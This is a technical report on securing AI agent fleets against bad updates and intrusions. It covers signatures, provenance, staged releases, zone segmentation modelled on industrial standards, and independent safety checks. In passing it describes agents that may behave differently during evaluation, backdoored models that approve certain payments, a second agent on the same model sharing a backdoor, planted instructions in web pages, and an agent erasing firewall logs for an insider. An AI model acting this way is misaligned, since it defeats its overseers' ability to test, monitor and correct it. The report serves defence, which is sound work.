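Operators usually can't tell from an update's contents what it will make their agents do. They can still check who released it, how the publisher built it and whether it is current, and they can install it on a few agents before the rest. Each check rules out only some problems. For example, SolarWinds' customers correctly confirmed who had released their update, but it contained a backdoor.

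### Who approved the file

A digital signature shows who approved a file and stays with the file wherever it goes. Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are therefore useful even if a package registry is very secure. Many companies get packages through mirrors, internal servers or offline transfers, which the registry's protections don't cover. For example, a factory might carry updates to isolated machines on a USB stick.

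The value of a signature depends on whose key made it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that npm signs every release with the registry's own key. That proves the file came from npm, but a thief who uploads a malicious release with a stolen token gets the same signature as the real maintainer. NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, can add its own signature alongside the author's, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that this is optional and that installers don't enforce it by default.

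LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March 2026 attack. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write in *Security Townhall Updates* that users should be able to recognise a malicious release even if a thief has the company's upload credentials. Signing makes this possible only if the company keeps the signing key away from those credentials. In March, LiteLLM stored its credentials for several services in one build environment, where the compromised Trivy scanner could read them. Users also need a reliable way to get the correct public key. LiteLLM advises them to fetch it from a fixed version of its source code that nobody can alter later.

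### How the publisher built it

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code, build service and instructions produced a file. in-toto is a format for recording each step, and SLSA is a standard that grades how well a build service protects its records. npm and PyPI call such records attestations. Both registries also support trusted publishing, which lets a project's automated release process upload files without a long-lived token that somebody could steal.

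A thief with a stolen upload token can publish a file, but usually can't produce an attestation, a record showing that the file came from the project's normal release process. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains how users could notice that the attestation is missing. A lock file lists the exact packages a program uses, and Python's newer format also records who published each one. If a package's attestation disappears from the lock file, a reviewer should find out why before installing the new version.

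Santos-Grueiro tested a similar rule from the package manager pnpm, which refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. In 12 past incidents, attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of them, including all eight from the Nx attack. Those 17 came from the five incidents in which the package had published provenance before. But the rule checks only the kind of evidence, so the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 past it by adding evidence of their own. It is safer to check that the record names the expected repository and release process.

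LiteLLM was one of the incidents that the rule missed. LiteLLM's early findings suggest that the attacker bypassed its build process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. This contradicts Cesarano and Monperrus, who cite the incident as a case of a compromised build system that issued valid signatures. Santos-Grueiro found no attestations on the project's earlier releases, and LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so customers had no provenance to check and a missing record would not have looked unusual.

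The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, shows that malicious software can carry valid signatures. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 attackers ran their code inside TanStack's own release process and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations that correctly named its repository and release process, so even a customer who checked those details would have accepted them.

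SLSA's Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs its records, and npm's built-in provenance meets that level. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing signing credentials. The SLSA project says a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument is sound because the attackers relied on one build affecting another. Both release runs failed after TanStack's tests caught a problem, so a simpler safeguard, an alert for packages published by failed runs, could also have exposed the attack within minutes.

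Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers between April 2023 and September 2026. TanStack may account for much of that total.

Someone else can catch a compromised build service by building the same source code on a separate system and comparing the results. This would have exposed the altered files at both SolarWinds and TanStack. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information. They completed a rebuild for 51% of npm packages without attestations, and 53% of those rebuilds matched the published package, for an overall match rate of about 27%. The overall rate was about 32% for PyPI, 56% for RubyGems and 65% for crates.io, the registry for the Rust language.

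Most mismatches had innocent causes, such as a slightly different version of a build tool. A company that refused every npm package without a matching rebuild would reject about three in four of these packages, nearly all of them harmless. Rebuilding is more practical for a vendor checking its own product, because the vendor knows exactly which tools it used.

### Dividing authority over updates

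A vendor that signs everything with one key can lose control of its updates if that key is stolen. The Update Framework, a design for software update systems, divides signing authority among four roles. According to its *Roles and metadata*, the root role lists the trusted keys for every role and how many signatures each role requires. The targets role signs the list of approved files. The snapshot role records which lists belong together, so nobody can combine parts of different releases. The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is current.

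Suppose a list needs signatures from three of five keys, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief steals at least three is about one in 100,000. If all five keys are on the same server, the chance is about 1%, the same as for a single key.

The timestamp protects against a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending customers an old list so they never learn of a security fix. Once the timestamp expires, the customer's software detects the problem. The software also refuses any list older than one it has already seen, so an attacker can't bring back a version with a known flaw. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular timestamps the most controversial part of the design because they address a fairly narrow threat. A vendor that forgets to renew the timestamp also blocks its own updates.

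Cars add another difficulty because each model needs a different combination of software. To choose the right combination on request, a server needs signing keys that are always online, where an intruder might reach them. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a solution with two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys to sign details of every available update, and the director repository uses online keys to sign instructions for which updates each car should install. The car installs an update only if both repositories have approved it. An intruder who broke into the director repository could still choose an unsuitable mix of genuine updates, but couldn't get the car to install their own software.

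Agent fleets could use the same division for their settings. An administrator's console would assign each agent one of several approved configurations, and creating a new configuration would require a key kept offline. An intruder in the console could then give an agent the wrong configuration but couldn't create a malicious one. But even urgent changes to the configurations would have to wait for someone with the key.

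### Which weights are running

A developer can sign a model's weights file, but many operators run a compressed copy that somebody else made, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that their signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor. The paper proposes that this person also sign a list of the original weights, settings and other inputs, so that anyone can repeat the compression and compare the results. A match would show that the copy came from those inputs, but not that every input was harmless.

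Nobody can check training in the same way. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure, even on the same machines, produce different weights because tiny differences in the calculations grow over millions of steps. A mismatch between runs is therefore not evidence of tampering. They suggest checking the predictable steps, such as preparing the data and compressing the model, by repeating them, and relying on records for the training itself.

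Hardware attestation can help identify the model on a particular machine. A protected part of the processor signs a report of what the machine has loaded, which can include a checksum of the weights. An operator could use this report to confirm that a rented server is running the approved weights. Customers of a hosted model can get these reports only if the vendor provides them. Cesarano and Monperrus say such hardware could also help record how a developer trained a model, but that this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

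None of these measures shows that a model behaves well. A signature or hardware report will correctly identify a model even if the model has a backdoor.

### One update from build to agent

Suppose a vendor that uses all of these defences releases a new version of its agent software, and a company wants to install it.

1. A programmer proposes a change, and a colleague reads and approves it.
2. The vendor's build service turns the source code into an installable file and signs a provenance record.
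3. A separate build service repeats the work. The vendor continues only if the two files match.
4. Several employees use their own keys to sign a list that contains the file's name and checksum.
5. The company's server downloads the file. It checks that the list is current and has enough signatures, that the checksum matches, and that the provenance record names the expected repository and build service.
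6. The company tries the file on test agents, and an administrator approves that exact checksum.
7. The agents install the approved file, a small group first.

Step 5 would stop an attacker who replaced the installer on the vendor's website, as in the Havex attacks, or who had only a stolen upload token. Step 3 would catch a compromised build system like the one at SolarWinds. The harmful instructions in Amazon Q were in the source code itself, so step 1 was the best chance to catch them. A fault like CrowdStrike's would show up at step 6, or at step 7 if the test machines differed from the real ones.

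If an update switches the agents to a new hosted model, the company can check only the model's ID and how it behaves in tests.

### Releasing an update in stages

Suppose an operator with 10,000 agents installs each update on 1% of them first, expands to 10% after 24 hours, and updates the rest after another 24 hours. If someone notices a fault and stops the release after 6 hours, the faulty update will have reached 100 agents. If they stop it after 30 hours, it will have reached 1,000, and after 48 hours, all 10,000.

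This works well for obvious, frequent faults, but a less frequent fault may not appear in time. If a fault gives each updated agent a one in 1,000 chance per day of failing visibly, the first 100 agents have only a 9.5% chance of revealing it in 24 hours. By the end of the second day, the chance rises to 67%. In the remaining third of cases, the update reaches the whole fleet before anyone sees a failure.

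Staging also lets the operator compare updated agents with the others, which can reveal faults that aren't obvious in any single agent. If each agent does 20 tasks a day and normally fails at 2% of them, the first 100 agents updated should fail about 40 times a day, and 60 failures would be very unlikely by chance. If each agent does only one task a day, a rise from two failures to three could easily be chance, so the operator needs a larger first group or a longer wait. The first group should also include every kind of work the fleet does, because a hundred agents that fix code won't reveal a fault in handling invoices.

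A comparison only works if the operator knows what changed. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse after its owners change the document index, a safety filter and the system prompt within two weeks. Nobody can tell which change was responsible. They recommend labelling every response with the versions of the model, prompt and other parts that produced it.

Staging does much less against hidden faults. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for about nine months, so even month-long stages would have delivered it to every customer. GPT-4o's flattery got through a small trial because OpenAI wasn't measuring it. An attacker can also make an update behave normally until the release is finished, whereas an accidental fault has no such planned delay.

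Many credential stealers are discovered quickly enough for staging to limit how many agents install them. The malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. Staging without a wait would still have let the first 100 agents install them. If those agents share their keys with the other 9,900, the thief gets keys that work for the whole fleet. The operator can avoid this by waiting a day before the first stage, or by giving the first group its own keys.

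The operator also needs to control the rollout stages, because if the vendor's server decides which agents get an update and when, an intruder on that server can send an update to every agent at once.

### Approval, pinning and rollback

The LiteLLM attack shows how many users don't pin their packages to an exact version. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. It also reported that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, much longer than the 40 minutes that LiteLLM reported. PyPI runs the registry and gives a detailed timeline, so its figures are probably more accurate.

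Pinning a dependency by version number alone is weak protection, because a publisher may be able to add new files to an old release. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, to prevent an attacker with a stolen token from poisoning a version that people already trust. Nobody is known to have done this. A lock file with checksums gives stronger protection, since the installer rejects any file that differs from the approved one.

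The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents use only tools and versions on an approved list, and that operators regularly check the list. Approving updates themselves protects operators from a mistake or an intruder at the vendor, as long as the person approving an update has time to examine it. Nobody has time to examine every update to thousands of packages, so it makes more sense to let routine changes through after automated checks and have a person examine those with a new publisher, a missing attestation or a new command that runs during installation.

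An operator can reverse a bad update by going back to an earlier version, provided it has kept all the parts that worked together. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that operators tune prompts and safety filters to a particular model, and that ordinary lock files don't record these connections. Restoring last month's prompt while keeping this month's model may therefore create an untested combination. Operators can restore a vendor's previous model if the vendor offers fixed model IDs and hasn't retired that model, although Cesarano and Monperrus say they can't.

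The Update Framework bans old lists, but a vendor can still roll back an update by signing a new list that names the older file as the current one. An attacker can't do this without the signing keys.

Industrial sites have long required approval before installing updates, and CISA advises them to test every patch on separate equipment. At a well-equipped plant, engineers typically wait for the control system's maker to confirm that a patch is compatible. They then try it on spare or simulated equipment, back up the controllers and install it during planned maintenance. If a controller has a standby, the engineers can update the standby first and switch back to the other controller if the updated one fails.

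Agent operators can do much of this more cheaply, because a test agent needs copies of some files and a fake payment account rather than a spare turbine. But the test may be less reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, which a pump controller running fixed logic normally won't do. A staged release is therefore still useful after testing, because the first group of agents to receive the update does real work.

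### Which defences would have helped

The table shows the likely effect of four defences if the publisher had adopted them, the operator had enforced them, and the publisher had kept its signing key separate from its upload credentials. "Slowed" means that, with the 48-hour release described above, the bad version would have reached fewer agents before anyone discovered it.

| Incident | Publisher's signature | Build provenance | Independent rebuild | Staged release |
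|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havex, 2013–14 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Missed |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Slowed |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Missed | Missed | Not possible | Missed |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Not applicable | Slowed |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
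| Nx, 2025 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Slowed |
| Cline, 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Slowed |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Slowed |
| TanStack, 2026 | Missed | Missed | Stopped | Slowed |
| Mastra, 2026 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear |
| AIR demonstration, 2026 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Copied skills, 2026 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
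| Agent Framework, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Signatures and provenance work best against stolen upload credentials, which attackers used in most of the recent cases. It is harder to judge whether these measures would have helped against NotPetya, because the attackers had access to M.E.Doc's code and may have been able to get their changes signed. A staged release would have done little to contain NotPetya, since one infected computer could infect a whole network.

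None of the four defences would catch the Amazon Q case, AIR's demonstration or the copied skills. Requiring a second person to approve each source code change could have helped in the Amazon Q case, and SLSA now has a separate set of levels for recording such reviews. The copied skills came from the attacker's own account, so a valid signature would only have confirmed that the attacker published them. An operator would have needed to read the changed setup document before allowing the update. Even that check would have failed in AIR's demonstration, because only the web page changed.

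The attacks on Viasat's modems and Ukraine's substations aren't in the table because the intruders sent commands through control channels.

### How many publishers and operators use these checks

Few packages have provenance records, though the share is higher among active projects. Solarin and colleagues found attestations or similar records for the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of that year's uploads included an attestation and more than 20% came through trusted publishing. Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51% of popular ones and 26% of a broader sample. An operator that relies mainly on popular packages can therefore check the provenance of many of them, but probably not of the obscure packages they depend on.

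Only 17.5% of the 1,654 npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's count of attacks since April 2023 had published provenance or used trusted publishing before they were attacked. A few large campaigns heavily affect that figure, and the plausible range is 6.5% to 44%.

Requiring signatures raises adoption much faster than encouraging them does. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file, and 99% of the packages Santos-Grueiro sampled there had one. Signing is less common for AI models. Cesarano and Monperrus cite 2023 research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and that publishers rarely signed it.

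Operators also have to enforce the checks, and false alarms discourage them from doing so. pnpm's rule is off by default. When Santos-Grueiro turned it on, 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install, as did 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One security fix for an older version of the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A maintainer had published the fix by hand, without provenance, so pnpm treated it as a possible takeover.

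Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 had made an exception for that release. An exception for one exact version does little harm, but 290 projects had exempted whole packages, so the rule would no longer flag a malicious release of those packages.

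## Dividing a fleet into separate zones

Checks on updates miss some bad ones, and they don't stop an intruder who logs in to a console and sends commands. Industrial engineers therefore also use segmentation: they divide equipment into groups and control what passes between them, so that a compromise in one group doesn't automatically reach the rest. Agent operators can do the same, but they have to divide more than the network, because separating two networks stops an intruder from moving between them but doesn't block an update or an administrator's command that both accept.

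### Zones, conduits and security levels

The main industrial standard for segmentation is IEC 62443, a series that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA) develop together. A zone is a group of assets with similar security needs, such as all the controllers on one production line. ISA (2020) defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. One conduit might carry sensor readings and alarms from a production line to the control room.

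ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standard, describes how a company draws its zones. The company lists its equipment and connections, makes a first estimate of what an attack could do, and groups the equipment based on that estimate. If the risk is higher than it will accept, it studies each zone and conduit in more detail, then writes down the protections each one needs. The standard requires or recommends separating business systems from control systems, and also separating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporary devices such as a contractor's laptop, and anything that connects through an outside network.

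Each zone then gets a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

- Level 1: casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2: a deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3: a sophisticated attack by people with moderate resources who know industrial systems.
- Level 4: a sophisticated attack by people with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation.

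The target can differ from the level the equipment is capable of and from the level it achieves in use. For example, some of the communication units at the Polish wind farms could check the signature on new software, but nobody had switched the check on.

IEC explains that a zone's full security level is a list of seven numbers, one each for identifying users, controlling what users can do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. One of its examples, (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), would suit a zone where secrecy matters little but tampering or an outage would be serious. If old equipment can't meet a requirement, the company can compensate in another way, perhaps by putting a firewall in front of a controller that has no passwords.

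The standard also limits how much security measures may disrupt a plant that has to keep running. According to ISAGCA, a zone's essential functions must continue even if its firewall closes and cuts the zone off from everything else. Agents that use a hosted model can't meet this requirement.

### The buffer network and one-way gateways

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its 2023 guide to OT security that firewalls allow connections only between neighbouring levels of the Purdue model, so that an office computer can't contact a valve controller directly. It also suggests making the rules for outgoing connections as strict as those for incoming ones. Strict outgoing rules neutralised the SolarWinds backdoor in some networks. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

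Engineers often place a buffer network, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the business network and the plant. If a manager wants yesterday's production figures, the plant copies them to a server in the DMZ and the manager reads them there, so the manager's computer never connects to the plant. An intruder who takes over the DMZ server can still attack the plant from there, so NIST advises companies to monitor these servers closely and prioritise their security fixes.

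A one-way gateway, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction, typically through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If one carries data up from level 2 to level 3, an intruder at level 3 cannot send commands to the controllers below, even with a valid password. An administrator can change a firewall's rules, but reversing a data diode requires rewiring it.

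The gateway also blocks useful incoming traffic. Engineers can't repair equipment remotely through it, and staff have to bring in updates another way, often on a USB stick. An employee could carry an altered installer, like those in the Havex attacks, into an isolated plant this way. Nor does the gateway stop secrets from leaving in the permitted direction.

### Remote access and zero trust

Many sites need remote access because their equipment is far from the people who maintain it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, recommends that all remote access go through a jump host, a well-protected computer in the DMZ between outside users and the plant.

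Suppose a vendor's engineer needs to repair one controller, and plant staff open access for two hours. The engineer logs in to the jump host with a password and a second check, such as a code from a phone, and connects from there only to that controller. The jump host records the session and sends the record to storage outside the plant, over a path that can't carry commands back in. The substations in Poland lacked the second login check. But a jump host is also a shared channel, and an intruder who controls it may reach everything behind it, so CISA wants operators to patch it regularly and monitor it continuously.

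A jump host is part of a broader approach called zero trust, in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the network. The system checks who is asking, what they want and how risky the request is, and its designers assume that an intruder is already inside. NIST explains that zones alone aren't enough, because a firewall between two zones doesn't stop an intruder from moving around within one of them.

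CISA says that copying zero trust from office networks to industrial ones without changes is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many old controllers can't check identities, and an access check that fails in an emergency could stop an operator from making a process safe. The agency recommends emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, expire quickly, and are strictly audited. It also suggests much finer divisions where equipment allows, such as letting a user read one value in a controller but not change it.

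### Keeping AI outside the plant

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners applies the same principles to AI. It recommends having the plant push data out to the AI system rather than giving the AI standing access to the plant. For data that has to cross into the business network, it recommends one-way transfer and a buffer that staff can audit.

For example, a model might predict when a generator will need repair. The plant sends temperature and vibration readings to the buffer, the model reads them there, and an engineer decides whether to act on its advice. An attacker who took over the model could recommend a harmful repair or hide a real fault, but couldn't switch off the generator. The attacker could also read the collected data, and the agencies warn that gathering plant data in one place gives attackers information they can use to plan a more damaging attack.

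This arrangement is harder to maintain when AI is built into the equipment, because some industrial devices now have AI features that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off. A buyer who doesn't ask may install a device that opens a new connection across the boundary.

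### Dividing an agent fleet part by part

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends that operators use segmentation to limit how far a failure spreads, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and keep agents in enclaves where they can't write to logs. It doesn't explain how to draw the boundaries. The method in IEC 62443 can help, because it groups assets by what an attack on them could do. A company using it would separate an agent that drafts invoices from one that pays them, even if both sat in the same part of its organisation chart.

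**Identities and keys.** The agencies want operators to give each agent a separate key, keep a register of approved agents, refuse any agent or key that isn't on it, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. CISA also advises industrial plants to set up their office and industrial login systems so that neither accepts logins from the other. For agents, this means an administrator's login in a low-risk zone shouldn't work in a high-risk one.

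Each zone needs its own task queue, planner and key gateway. Otherwise an intruder in a shared queue can send work to every zone. Agents in different zones may still have to exchange results, but the operator can restrict that connection. A form with fixed fields, such as a file name and a test result, leaves much less room than free text for a message that could sway the receiving agent.

**Tools.** The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using separate agents to coordinate, read and act. An agent that reads web pages and customer emails is the most exposed to planted instructions, so it is safest to give it no tools that can change anything. Agents that make changes can then be restricted to checked requests. The directorate also says that no agent should be able to alter its own permissions.

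In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write anywhere on the device. Operators can prevent this by having the software around the agent write the logs and by sending them to storage the agent can't reach. CISA recommends a similar one-way path for records of remote access to plants.

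A company can release updates one zone at a time. A new feature can go to the lowest-risk zone first and reach the most important one after a few days. Urgent security fixes should instead go first to the agents most exposed to the internet, which need them soonest. A company can also use a second vendor's model in some zones.

### One fleet before and after

One of the five companies in the earlier example has 2,000 coding agents that help maintain a payment service. At first they share one network, one task queue and one administrator account. The company then creates three zones: one for 1,400 development agents that write code, one for 500 review agents that test it, and one for 100 release agents that install approved code on the live service.

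The table compares two ways of dividing the fleet into zones. In one, the company only puts firewalls between the zones. In the other, it also gives each zone its own queue, key gateway and administrator. The review and release agents use a second vendor's model and agent software, and the release zone has its own login system. Each number is the most agents an attacker could reach from one starting point.

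| What the attacker takes over | No zones | Firewalls only | Separate control as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, then others over the network | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| A task queue | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| A key gateway | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| An administrator account for settings | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| One vendor's model or agent software | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| The company's main login system | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
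| The code repository, or a package that both vendors use | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Firewalls alone improve only the first row and leave the other channels open, because every agent still receives the same model, obeys the same administrator and collects work from the same queue. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for segmented fleets has the same limit.

Separate control reduces the potential harm by more than it reduces the number of agents an intruder can reach. An intruder who takes over the development zone still gets 70% of the fleet, but none of the 100 agents that can change the live payment service. To change that service, the intruder would have to write malicious code and get it through review. Using a second vendor for the review agents helps here, because otherwise copies of a backdoored development model would be checking its work.

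All three zones have to share the code repository, because the fleet's purpose is to move code between them. The repository therefore links otherwise separate zones, like the USB stick that carries updates into an isolated plant. The company can limit each zone's access so that development agents can only propose changes, review agents can only comment on them, and release agents can read only approved versions. Requiring a person's approval before release adds a check that doesn't depend on any model.

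Separate administrator accounts only help if different people hold them, or if one person uses a different computer for each. Otherwise an intruder on one laptop can still get into all three zones.

The risk of losing the whole fleet can't fall below the risk from the channels that all zones share. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over a channel that the company could separate, and a 0.5% chance of taking over one that has to stay shared. Without zones, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 2.5%, and adding only firewalls doesn't change it. Giving each zone separate control of the first channel lowers it to just over 0.5%. Creating thirty zones instead of three would leave it at about 0.5%, and if each zone's own channels carried the same 2% risk, the chance of at least one incident somewhere would rise from about 6% to 46%. These probabilities are invented,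 but they show why a company with a few well-separated zones should work on its remaining shared channels before it adds more zones.

### How well segmentation works in practice

CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective security controls in industrial networks, but gives no figures for how often it stops an attack or what it costs. The attacks described earlier provide better, though mixed, evidence. Separation probably protected Viasat's government customers, but intruders in Ukraine crossed the boundary with valid logins, and attackers entered the smaller Polish heating plant through a private network that was supposed to be safe.

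These cases can't show how often dividing a fleet into zones works. A company that stops an intruder at a firewall rarely publishes a report about it, so the public record probably overrepresents failures. But a company with many zones and no incidents may not have faced a determined attacker.

The reasons zones fail are clearer. CISA lists supposedly isolated networks that someone has connected to others, misconfigured virtual networks, and access rules that allow too much. Shared logins also weaken the boundary between zones. The hacking group Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, steals login databases from office networks. If the plant's network accepts the same logins, the group can get in by logging in as an employee.

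Most products that watch individual computers for attacks rely on the vendor's servers, which an isolated plant can't reach. CISA's solution is a server in the DMZ that downloads the updates and passes them inward, so the plant's computers never contact the vendor. This keeps intruders from using a vendor connection to reach the plant directly, but a bad update would still get through. CrowdStrike's faulty content update could have reached a plant this way if the server had forwarded it immediately.

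Money and staff limit how far a company can divide its fleet. CISA warns that tools for listing equipment may cost too much to install in every segment, and suggests covering the largest or most important ones. Ordinary network scans can knock old devices offline, so engineers have to map them by listening to traffic instead. The work also needs people who understand both security and the physical process. Operators in many plants share accounts, which NIST notes can prevent a company from fully applying zero trust.

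Agent operators have some advantages here. They can create a new queue or account in minutes, without stopping a turbine, and can test a boundary by having a harmless agent in one zone try to reach another. Their main difficulty is that agents are often useful because they work across code, email and payments, so employees will keep asking for exceptions. Each exception is a new conduit that someone has to monitor.

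### Dividing a fleet or managing it centrally

Central management has security benefits. One team can install an urgent fix on every agent at once, and can notice when the same odd request appears in three zones, whereas three separate teams might each see one request and ignore it. Good security staff are also scarce. NIST leaves companies to choose between one central security team and several regional ones, and notes that the supply of qualified people may affect the choice.

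Slow patching can easily lose a company more agents than a shared account does. Suppose the 2,000 agents need ten urgent fixes a year, and separate teams take three days longer than a central team to install each one. If each day of delay gives attackers a 0.1% chance of taking over a given zone, the company loses an average of 60 agents a year to the delay. Now suppose that each administrator account has a 0.3% chance of being stolen each year. The company would lose an average of six agents a year to theft whether it used one account for the whole fleet or three separate accounts, as in the earlier four-channel example. Separate teams therefore lose more agents on average, but they make it nearly certain that no single theft will compromise all 2,000. That may justify the extra losses for a payment service but not for a fleet that writes marketing copy.

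The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise agent operators to use isolation, but also to have a central service check every request an agent makes. If all zones use one such service, an intruder who controls it could approve harmful actions throughout the fleet. Running a separate copy in each zone avoids this. A central team can still write the rules for all the copies, as long as a local administrator has to approve any change before it takes effect.

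An operator can resolve much of the dispute by separating monitoring from control. Every zone can send its logs over one-way paths to a central team, which can then see the whole fleet but can't control it. This is compatible with CISA's advice for plants, in which the agency wants each zone to be able to run by itself but recommends sending records of remote access out of the plant. An intruder in the central log store could read a great deal and might delete evidence, but couldn't give orders to agents.

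Updates can follow a similar pattern. The central team tests each fix and sets a deadline, and an administrator in each zone installs it. If the deadline for urgent fixes is a few hours, most of the disadvantage in the example above goes away. This requires someone on duty in every zone, which a company with two administrators can't manage. Such a company would do better to run most of its agents centrally and keep separate control only for the few that can move money or change a live service.

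## Safe states, independent shutdown and recovery

Dividing a fleet into zones limits how many agents an intruder can reach, but the operator still has to deal with the agents the intruder did reach. Industrial engineers prepare for this by defining a plant's safe state, a condition in which it does no harm even if nobody can trust its normal controls. They then build separate equipment to bring the plant to that state. Agent operators can usually stop their agents, but stopping isn't always safe, and the stop command may pass through the system the intruder controls.

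### A separate system with one job

Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs at a pressure of 8 bar and could burst at 20. An ordinary controller adjusts the feed to keep the pressure steady. The reactor also has a safety instrumented system with its own sensor, controller and valve. If the pressure passes 15 bar, this system closes its valve to cut off the feed. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes that these systems have traditionally run independently of a plant's other equipment. An intruder who takes over the ordinary controller could raise the pressure, but the safety system should still close the valve.

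The safety system's logic is simple enough to check completely. An engineer can simulate a pressure of 16 bar and see whether the valve closes. Nobody can test a language model this thoroughly, because it can receive too many possible inputs.

A safety system can still fail without anyone noticing. If its valve sticks open, the plant runs normally until a test or an emergency reveals the fault. Engineers estimate this risk from the rate of hidden failures, λ, and the time between tests, T. The chance that the system has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next one, so the average is λT/2. With two hidden failures per million hours and one test a year (8,760 hours), the result is

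λT/2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.009.

If the pressure rises too high at a random moment, there is a 0.9% chance that the safety system won't work. This assumes that every test finds every hidden failure and that engineers repair each one immediately.

A second channel, with another sensor, controller and valve, reduces the risk a great deal if it fails independently. The chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year, or about 0.0001. But two channels often share a weakness. A technician may set both sensors wrongly, or both valves may come from the same bad batch. If a share f of failures affects both channels at once, the average becomes approximately

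f λT/2 + [(1 − f)λT]²/3.

With f = 10%, this is about 0.001, roughly nine times worse than with full independence. Shared failures cause more than 90% of the remaining risk, so adding a third channel with the same weakness would help little. Testing more often would help more. Even a single channel has an average failure probability of only 0.0007 if engineers test it monthly.

These formulas describe accidental faults. An attacker would look for whatever the channels share, such as the laptop that engineers use to program both controllers.

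### A second agent as a check

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that a second agent check each new task against policy before the first agent carries it out. They recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. This can catch some mistakes. For example, if the first agent has read a malicious web page and the second hasn't, the second may well reject what the first proposes.

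Two agents on the same model are much less independent than two well-separated safety channels. Suppose each approves 10% of harmful tasks. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve the same harmful task 1% of the time. With the error correlation of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, the figure would be 4.2%, and with their 0.26 across families it would still be 3.3%. (They measured false claims, so the correlation for harmful tasks may differ.)

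A compromised model is a worse problem than an ordinary mistake. If an attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model approve certain payments, a second agent running the same model has the same backdoor and adds no protection against those payments. A short program that refuses any payment above $10,000 doesn't depend on the model. It can't tell whether an invoice is genuine, but an engineer can test it fully, and a model update doesn't change it.

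### TRITON and the safety controllers

A safety system protects a plant from an intruder only if the intruder can't reach the safety system too. The FBI reports that in June and August 2017 attackers used the TRITON malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute that the Russian government controls. The developers designed TRITON for one controller model running a small range of software versions, so they had probably studied the equipment in detail.

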